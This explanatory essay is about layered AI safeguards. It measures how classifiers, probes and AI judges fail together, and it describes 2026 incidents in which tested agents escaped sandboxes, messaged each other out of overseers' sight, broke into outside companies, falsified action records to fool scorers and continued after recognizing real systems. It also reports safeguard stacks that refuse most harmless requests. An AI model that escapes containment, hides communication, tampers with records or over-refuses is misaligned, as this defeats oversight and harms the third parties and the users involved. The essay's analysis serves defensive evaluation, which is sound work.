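To deter an attacker, a defender must make every attractive option poor enough to reject. Suppose the saboteur will act only if some attack has at least a 15% chance of success. Cutting the chance at the warehouse to 10% while the data center remains at 20% shifts the attack to the data center. Cutting both to 10% prevents it. Bier found that as attacking becomes more costly for the attacker, the best level of defensive spending first rises, because deterrence becomes achievable, and then falls, because few attackers would try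 anyway.

Strengthening targets one by one does little when there are very many similar ones. If an attacker is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 bridges, and losing one would cost $100 million, perfect protection for a single bridge saves at most $100,000 per attempted attack on average, and nothing if the attacker moves to another bridge. Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) therefore compares defending sites with spending on intelligence or border security, which protects every site when it succeeds. An attacker can't avoid these measures by choosing another bridge, but border security doesn't stop someone already inside the country, and a plot that intelligence misses threatens all 1,000 bridges.

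## Measuring whether AI safeguards fail together

A company that runs a chatbot or an AI agent must also choose between adding layers and strengthening the ones it has. These layers are AI safeguards, measures that stop an AI system from causing or assisting harm. The table lists the usual safeguards and something each may share with the others.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it may share |
|---|---|---|
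| Trained refusal | The model declines harmful requests | The underlying model, with a classifier from the same family |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate programs, often AI models themselves, check the user's message and the model's answer | Training data, and languages that both handle badly |
| Probe | A small detector reads the model's internal activity | The model itself, so whatever misleads it may mislead the probe |
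| Rules on actions | Fixed rules block certain actions by an agent, such as deleting a database | The records and connections that other safeguards also rely on |
| Account monitoring | Staff or software look for patterns across a user's messages and can close the account | Warnings from the classifiers, so a message they miss may never count |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* illustrates the usual calculation, which multiplies the layers' miss rates, with made-up figures. If the model, an input classifier and an output classifier miss 40%, 30% and 50% of attacks, all three together miss 6%. According to the book, this calculation fails when the layers come from the same model family or miss attacks in the same language. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that nobody had measured whether any pair of these safeguards fails independently,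 so they tried to measure it.

### Three questions about the same safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed added seven safeguards to Vicuna-7B, a small language model from 2023 with weak refusal training. The most important was a guard model, a separate AI model that classifies both messages and answers. The others were two probes, two statistical filters for unusual text, a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a program that sends the model several altered copies of each message and uses the majority response.

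They then ran an automated attack that had information about which safeguards it faced. They used it to try to get answers to 100 harmful requests, three times each, so most of their rates come from 300 attempts. They asked three questions that earlier work, including a draft of their own, had confused with one another.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Do the same requests get past each safeguard? | Attack each safeguard separately, with wording adapted to it |
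| Do safeguards miss the same input? | Show every safeguard the same 800 prompts |
| What gets past the assembled stack? | Attack all the safeguards at once |

A request can defeat two safeguards separately without defeating them together. Suppose someone wants instructions for forging concert tickets. One wording gets past the input classifier and another gets the model to answer, but no single wording does both, so the two safeguards together still stop the request.

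When the attack faced the safeguards one at a time, it tended to succeed on the same requests. Excluding the guard model, the correlation between any two safeguards was between 0.49 and 0.65, where 1 means exactly the same requests and 0 means no relation. But two runs of the attack against the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, with or without safeguards, and Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated that this difference in difficulty accounted for 71% of the average correlation. Eckhardt and Lee had explained joint failures of computer programs in the same way. If difficulty is the main cause, replacing one filter with another will not help much.

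In the test with identical prompts, several safeguards blocked few or none of the 800 prompts. One text filter and one probe blocked none, the other filter blocked 7, and the other probe blocked 30. The guard model blocked 786. A researcher who compared only the two safeguards that blocked nothing would find a perfect correlation and might conclude that they shared a weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed avoided this mistake by also running the prompts on the unprotected model.

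The idle filter's miss rate was 100% for one type of attack and 0% for another.

### What got past the assembled stack

With no safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of attempts. The table shows what happened with the safeguards in place.

| Safeguards | Multiplying the separate rates | Requests that beat every safeguard separately | Best single safeguard | Attacked together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
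| Six, without the guard model | 14% | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| All seven | 0.4% | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let through four times as many attacks as would be expected from multiplying their individual miss rates. They did only eight points better than the best of the six alone.

The 47% prediction is more careful because it counts only requests that beat all six safeguards, but it was still too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, though luck must explain some of it too. When they attacked the two text filters as a pair, 72% of attempts succeeded, against 65% predicted, even though those filters blocked almost nothing and so had little opportunity to interact. The attack does not succeed every time, even on the same request. The prediction counts a request only if the attack succeeded in two separate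 runs, while an attacker who faces both filters at once has to succeed only once.

They repeated the work on Llama-2-7B, another small model from 2023, which refuses far more readily. Attacks on the unprotected model succeeded 15% of the time. Six safeguards together let through 6.3% of attempts, compared with the predicted 1.3% and 5.3% for the best single safeguard. With the guard model added, none of 300 attempts succeeded.

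The Llama-2 results also show that a block rate can overstate the protection a probe adds. One of the probes blocked 48 of 100 attack prompts, but the unprotected model had complied with only one of those 48 requests.

### The guard model and a second attack

The guard model let through 3% of attacks, while the other six safeguards each let through between 65% and 75%. Anyone choosing safeguards based on these results would keep the guard model and drop most of the others.

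Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second automated attack, which tested about a thirtieth as many prompts per request. As expected, it did worse than the first attack against every safeguard except the guard model. It got past the guard model 19% of the time, slightly less often than it succeeded against the unprotected model (22%). An attacker who could use either method would have got past the guard model on 64 of the 300 attempts, or 21%, seven times the rate in the original test.

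### Harmless requests

Any safeguard can refuse harmless requests, and a request is answered only if it passes all of them. Adding layers therefore increases false refusals, unless the layers refuse the same harmless requests. Overlap limits false refusals, but it is a disadvantage when the layers are supposed to catch different attacks.

Without safeguards, Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones. It refused 26 with the guard model and 39 with the standing instruction. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the 100 requests were refused by at least one of them. If the safeguards had refused independently, that number would have been 81.

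The full stack refused 83 of the 100 harmless requests, including all 60 predicted refusals and 23 requests that no safeguard refused by itself. Two of the safeguards change what the model receives, and Alotaibi and Ahmed think the combination produces refusals that neither causes alone. The stack also refused 398 of a separate set of 400 harmless requests. Llama-2, which refused half of the first 100 even without safeguards, refused all 500 with the full stack.

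Attacks succeeded 2% of the time against the full stack and 3% of the time against the guard model alone, a difference that could easily be chance. But adding the other six safeguards raised false refusals from 26% to 83%, a harm that a developer who saw only the attack results might miss.

These rates are not estimates for current products, because both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Alotaibi and Ahmed do not claim that the results hold for larger models, companies' private safeguards or longer conversations. Their automatic grader also missed some successful attacks that a human reader counted. The method works only on safeguards that fail fairly often, and the guard model failed so rarely under the first attack that its correlations with the others meant little.

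### AI judges and fixed rules

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested much stronger models on a different job. Developers often check what an AI agent is about to do before letting it act, for example before it deletes files or sends a password somewhere. Yang collected 1,119 such actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. Yang ran each one through a layer of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in its text, and through four AI judges, three from Anthropic's Claude family and one from OpenAI. No attacker adapted to the layers.

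Two of the Claude judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If they had failed independently, they would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. The rules were slightly worse than either judge, missing 13.4%. But the rules and one of those judges both missed the same action only 1.3% of the time, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently. Pairing that judge with the rules therefore let fewer dangerous actions through than pairing it with the other judge.

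Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The result is the number of independent layers, each missing a share g, that would miss as much as the real stack. For the two judges, g is 10.5%. One such layer misses 10.5% and two independent ones miss 1.1%, so a joint rate of 5.2% falls in between, at about 1.3 layers. The rules and the judge come out at about 2.1.

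The table gives the results when an action that a layer refers to a human counts as missed.

| Layers | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| All four judges | 1.65 |
| The rules and one judge | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| The rules and all four judges | 2.8 |

The last figure is shaky because only two dangerous actions got past all five layers.

The count can exceed one even when only one of two layers helps. If one layer misses 50% of attacks, another misses 10%, and the first misses everything the second does, the formula gives 1.5 layers because the miss rates are unequal. Yang therefore reports the lowest count possible for the given miss rates beside each actual count. The formula also doesn't account for how good the layers are. Two independent layers that each miss 90% of attacks count as two full layers, although together they let through 81%.

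Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and paired it with each of the others. The pairs were equivalent to 1.3 to 1.4 layers, about the same as two judges from one company. Yang cites earlier work that similarly found that models from different companies usually agree when both are wrong.

Individual miss rates were much less stable than these counts. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 17% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. In Yang's repeat of the test, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 4% and wrongly flagged 20%. Pairs of judges were still worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules combined with one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.2.

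### What a layer adds

A layer's individual score was a poor guide to how much it added to a stack. For each group of three judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three missed. Across the four possible groups, the rules caught 86 of these and the remaining judge caught 22. Yang then added rules written for cloud computing, which cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the expanded set caught the same 86. At least one judge in every group had already stopped each additional action it caught.

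Rules also catch only the actions someone has written them to cover. On a set of 87 dangerous actions involving cloud services and similar systems, the standard rules missed 53%. On a collection from another research team, they missed 77% and the judges missed 60% to 73%. On that second collection, the misses of the rules and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

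Yang does not claim that the rules and the judges are independent, even in the main test. The 1.3% comes from seven of 560 actions, so the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 2.6%.

The bigger problem is that nobody in the test was trying to get through. Yang points out that someone who has studied the rules can word an action to avoid them all, which leaves only the judge to stop it. If the judge still has a 10.5% miss rate, this attacker succeeds about eight times as often as the test suggests. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) cites a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich in which adaptive attacks beat 12 published defenses more than 90% of the time, although most of those defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

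The human reviewer is a layer too. The OpenAI judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person instead of blocking them. Its miss rate is 1.4% if someone reads those referrals in time and 9.8% if nobody does. Yang had no data on reviewers, so he reported every result both ways. Counting referrals as caught instead of missed changed five conclusions, each in favor of the judge that referred the most.

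### Reviewers with the same evidence

Reviewers can also rely on the same information, as Y-12's guards did with their neglected alarms. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates a panel of three AI reviewers that decides by majority vote. The panel was wrong on 0.4% of unsafe tasks when its information was sound, and on 99.6% when all the reviewers received a faulty observation. A shared faulty tool raised the error rate from 0.4% to 97.8%, and a shared mistake in a computation raised it from 0.2% to 82.2%. The simulation doesn't show how often such faults occur. A real panel could do better if one reviewer gathered its own evidence.

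### Adjusting the multiplication for correlation

Several authors accept that safeguards are not independent and use an assumed correlation to correct the product of the layers' miss rates. The exact correction is the covariance of those miss rates, which has to be measured.

Patil proposes seven layers for government chatbots and calculates how often one type of attack would get past four of them. The assumed miss rates are 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%, and their product is 0.045%. To allow for correlation, Patil uses

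P = (product of the miss rates)^(1−ρ) × (highest miss rate)^ρ

where ρ runs from 0 for independent layers to 1 for complete correlation. At ρ = 1 the formula gives 30%, the miss rate of the worst layer. But the joint rate cannot exceed the best layer's 5%, so Patil's printed result of 8.2% for ρ = 0.7 is impossible. The formula itself gives 4.3% there.

The main problem, which a correct formula would not fix, is that nobody has measured ρ for these layers. Depending on ρ, the estimate can fall anywhere from 0.045%, if the layers fail independently, to 5%, if their failures overlap completely. In Patil's simulation, four of the proposed layers caught every gradual attack, the kind the calculation covers, but missed 27% of all adversarial scenarios.

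Engineers use the beta factor for pumps that fail from a common cause. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies it to three AI agents that vote, starting from the strongest agent's failure rate. The program that counts the votes can also fail, and adding agents does not make that less likely.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta factor to AI systems that check other AI systems. They start from a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. They calculate that if each judge misses 10% of problems, a shared cause could account for up to 46% of those misses, far above the 0.5% to 5% that IEC 61508 gives for signal-processing units. Up to 4.6% of problems would get past all the judges, however many there were, while two reviewers that failed independently would miss only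 1%.

Ghanem and Al-Bander call 4.6% an upper limit because the correlation between pairs of judges does not determine how often larger groups fail together. Suppose each judge misses 10% of dangerous actions and any two miss 5% together. This could happen in at least two ways. The judges may share a blind spot, 4.7% of dangerous actions that they all miss, and independently miss a few of the others. Or a fifth of the actions may be hard, with each judge independently missing half of those and none of the rest.

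| Judges | Blind spot: all miss | Hard cases: all miss | Hard cases: attacker who sends only those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Testing only two judges doesn't show whether they share a blind spot or just tend to miss the same hard cases. With ten judges, the stack with the shared blind spot misses more than 200 times as many dangerous actions as the other. An attacker who finds the blind spot gets through every time, however many judges there are, but extra judges still help against an attacker who sends only hard cases. A developer who plans to rely on five judges therefore needs to test all five together and examine the actions they all missed.

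Some results in this literature follow almost entirely from their assumptions. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider four classes of fault that an AI agent might miss. They calculate that an internal audit using a second agent from the same model family would catch and report 5.9% of the missed faults in two of the classes, and none in the other two. To get 5.9%, they assume that 90% of the second agent's misses come from a shared cause and that the audit team reports 60% of what it finds. They state both assumptions, so a reader with better figures can redo the calculation. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) likewise assumes that each pair of layers in a caregiving robot fails together 2% of the time, and labels its figures illustrative.

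Measuring the correlation between safeguards' failures is better than assuming it, but the result describes only the attacks tested. Under the first attack on Vicuna, the guard model's failures looked almost uncorrelated with those of the other safeguards because it blocked nearly everything. A formula fitted to those results could not have predicted the 19% that got past it under the second attack.

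## Judging a reliability claim for layered AI safeguards

Alotaibi, Ahmed and Yang could send the same attacks through every layer because they had access to all the layers. Most people who have to judge an AI safeguard, such as a regulator or a hospital buying a chatbot, have only the information the developer gives them.

OpenAI described its own layers in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). 日本時事新聞's detailed Japanese summary, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four. Alignment training teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. Isolation limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach. Blocking safeguards, such as classifiers, screen requests and actions and stop the dangerous ones. Monitoring looks for abnormal behavior so that staff can intervene. If one layer fails, OpenAI expects the others to prevent the harm, reduce it or raise an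 alarm.

The company relies on different layers at different stages.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main layers |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation, monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees, with access to the internet and company systems | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organizations | Alignment, classifiers, later investigation of misuse |

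A miss rate measured on the public product therefore says little about the research version.

### A list of layers and a testable claim

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, gives no miss rate for its safeguard layers, individually or together. It defines severe harm, for example an incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion, but not how unlikely such an incident must be. OpenAI promises to reduce risks to "acceptable levels." Its *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is rewriting, similarly requires it to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks before it releases a highly capable model.

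Outsiders cannot test a promise like that, but they could test a claim that three experts with ordinary accounts, working in November 2026, needed at least 200 hours to get past all the layers together. This claim can be tested because it specifies the work factor, the attacker and the date.

To check a developer's claim, an assessor can take these steps:

1. Name the attacker.
2. List the routes to the harm and the layers on each.
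3. Ask for the miss rate or work factor of all the layers together on each route.
4. Compare the time from alarm to response with the time the attacker needs.
5. Find out who ran the tests, with what access, for how long, and whether they changed their attacks as they learned.
6. Date the result, and ask what has changed since.

### Naming the attacker and the routes

Nuclear regulators specify the attacker that a site must defeat. OpenAI's governance framework instead describes whom a model could help. Its middle tier for biological risk covers models that could help a novice create a known threat, and its top tier covers models that could help an expert develop a new one. The person described in a tier can differ from the attacker the safeguards must stop, because a novice who copies an expert's published method of getting past the safeguards is as hard to stop as the expert.

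An expert team, a hostile government and an employee would probably use different routes, and some routes avoid several layers at once. The weights in the table are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers.

| Route | Layers the attacker still faces |
|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Alignment training, classifiers, monitoring |
| Account approved for sensitive work | Vetting of the applicant, monitoring |
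| Internal version before release | Whichever safeguards the developer has switched on |
| Stolen weights | Alignment training, which the thief can try to undo |
| Openly released model | Alignment training, which anyone can try to undo |

Suppose a company shows that attackers with ordinary accounts have a 1% chance a year of getting dangerous help, and that a government has a 5% chance of stealing the weights. Better classifiers might cut the 1% to 0.1%, but the chance of theft would still be 5%. OpenAI's governance framework also lists layers against theft, including encryption, approval by several people, staff screening and outside penetration tests. An assessor would need a separate figure for how long those layers would hold out, and against which attackers.

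Anyone can further train an openly released model, so its remaining safeguards have to survive that training. In October 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported on protein models whose developers had removed dangerous data before training. It found the method effective, but not necessarily durable once someone trains the model further. The institute also tested whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from a published paper. If they can, restricting access to the original tool offers less protection.

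### Hours of testing

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. The institute's testers needed 40 times as much expert time on one as on the other to find a jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning a way to override the safeguards against it. According to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours.

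The improvement is large, but the later model still resisted attack for no more than about a working day. Forty times ten minutes, for example, is under seven hours. At $200 an hour, that would cost about $1,300, which many attackers could afford. The trend also holds only for certain models and kinds of request, and protection varies between companies, so a developer can't apply the figure to its own product.

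As of December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. In February 2026 it introduced an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems. A work factor that counts only the hours of human experts is therefore out of date for an attacker who can automate the search. Developers should also report how much computing such a search takes.

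A test in which nobody gets through can also mislead. Suppose testers spend 300 hours on a set of safeguards and find nothing. If the chance of success in each hour is constant, as it roughly was for the Swedish students in their standard phase, this would happen 5% of the time even if the true average were 100 hours per success. At that average, ten groups that each spent 50 hours on the same safeguards would have a better than 99% chance that at least one got through.

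The testers should attack all the layers at once, because the result then doesn't rely on assuming that the layers fail independently. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI described a program in which outside teams try to bypass all of its defenses from end to end, as a determined and well-funded attacker would. In its governance framework, however, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside experts' views. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company says that outside parties test its most capable models.

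### Models that looked for gaps

In July 2026, the attackers were AI models that OpenAI was testing for their ability to break into software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the AI agents got out. Many were working on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They found flaws in an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes, and used the service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

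Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, though they were not following an order to attack anyone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research sent three researchers to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the attack was mainly a search for clues about how the test was scored.

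OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but both barriers depended on the same software service, which made it a common cause of failure. Once the agents could share discoveries, each could start from what the others had found, so the work needed to get out added up when it should have multiplied. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that others could use the results. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which wiped the messages, but by July 8 the agents had found another way to communicate.

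The number of agents mattered too. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. If 20,000 agents each try once to get past layers that together fail one time in 10,000, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%. One success may be enough if that agent can tell the others how it got through.

OpenAI had switched off several layers, namely its usual classifiers, its automatic review of actions and its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, to test what the models could do with reduced safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do, which in effect means it had planned for too weak an attacker.

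OpenAI later found that its public product's instructions and surrounding software could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. An assessor needs figures like this, measured against a specified attacker and task. But a hundredfold cut would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and OpenAI built the test after the event.

Other cases suggest that the July event was not isolated. In another test, OpenAI told a model to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service. A public project's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model found a hole in its sandbox to do so. This took an hour, which is the sandbox's time to defeat with this model as the attacker.

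After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organizations, beginning in April, during tests run with an outside partner (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the access to a misconfigured test and reports that 141,006 runs were reviewed. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, but the miss rate of the models' training should be calculated only over runs that had an open path to the outside. If there were only 300 of those, the rate would be one in a hundred.

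The models had their safety training, but the usual classifiers and monitoring were off. SecurityBrief US reports that Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached real systems but continued. Mythos 5 suspected this but concluded it was still in a simulation. Only an internal research model stopped. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the three organizations had not noticed the intrusion.

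Meta has disclosed similar incidents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In May 2026, before any of these disclosures, METR documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including sandbox escapes and attempts to cover their tracks (summarized in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state says were at least 80 escapes from test environments.

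### From alarm to stop

OpenAI had early warnings in the Hugging Face case. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents were messaging each other and had forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident at the software service on July 5 did not know how significant these findings were, and the tests resumed. The agents took control of Hugging Face servers on July 11, eight days before OpenAI's security alert on July 19.

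OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the company had already improved its monitoring using what it learned from its investigation, so the result is weak evidence about how the system would handle a different kind of incident. OpenAI also replayed some past cases with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions, and it judged all the misses to be minor. An assessor would want to see how many misaligned actions there were and how many the safeguards caught.

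The new system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A control system for research jobs then stops the model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If each stage of the response takes the longest time allowed, the agents have about an hour before they are stopped. On July 11, several hours passed between the first successful exploit against Hugging Face and control of its servers, so an hour would have been soon enough if the first step had set off the alarm. An hour would be far too long for an intrusion that takes ten minutes.

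The system was tested by a real incident on September 20, when, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training used a configuration error to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. The alert may not have counted as severe, but deciding to stop the job still took much longer than the 35 seconds OpenAI now advertises for carrying out a stop. The company has since made the stop automatic when monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet.

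OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers. It now trains such models without live internet access, inside a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary, and has teams of its strongest models try to get out. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, groups what those teams found into escapes from virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Anthropic also tightened its controls on evaluations and monitoring.

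### The argument over layering

OpenAI argues for layers because it thinks no single safeguard is good enough alone. In 2025, it argued that restricting a model's knowledge or vetting its users would not be enough, because defenders and attackers in computer security use the same techniques. It says that alignment training can't yet prevent harm by itself, and after July it concluded that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models. The September escape is good evidence for this view. Isolation failed, but monitoring detected the failure, and the only known damage was a question sent to a chatbot.

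That success depended on the monitor being able to recognize the agent's behavior. In July, at least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale. The agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people, and they showed no interest in falsifying the reasoning itself, so monitors that read it would still have had good evidence. But monitoring then depends partly on training, because the monitor is weaker if a model stops writing down its plans. OpenAI's governance framework already describes a more capable tier of model that could reliably evade such monitoring.

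Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's own report showed little self-reflection about its decisions and safety culture (*METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). This is close to Reason's argument about industrial plants. The people who switched off the monitors, kept the tests running and failed to pass on the May warning worked for the same organization, and a new sandbox would not change how they make such decisions.

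The two sides agree on more than it may seem. OpenAI also changed its training and its rules for escalating warnings and deciding who can stop a run, and it has held back models that needed more safety work. The critics are right that such changes are harder to verify than a network barrier, but they have not shown that a developer could safely remove any of the layers.

### What a safety case would have to contain

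A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complex behavior that is hard to predict. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment.

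OpenAI's governance framework already requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate the justification. A justification for layers that must keep a research model from reaching the internet could include the following.

| Claim | Evidence a reviewer would need |
|---|---|
| The assumed attacker is strong enough | What the model does in tests with most safeguards off, and how many copies will run |
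| The barriers hold | Hours of attempts by models at least as capable, with the results of the successful ones |
| One fault can't open several barriers | A list of the services, passwords and staff that they share |
| The monitor notices an escape | Its catch rate on staged escapes that its builders have not seen |
| Staff stop the job in time | Timed drills, including some at night |
| The case is still valid | The date, and the changes that would require a new one |

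OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July. A case based on that test would have had to address the second and third rows, because the agents found previously unknown flaws in a service that the sandboxes shared.

A developer that writes its own safety case can leave out awkward evidence, so it matters what outsiders can see. METR recommends that investigations cover which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises, had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Their investigation is strong evidence of how the agents behaved, but it did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs. Outsiders would have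 to attack those repairs before anyone could put a number on their reliability.
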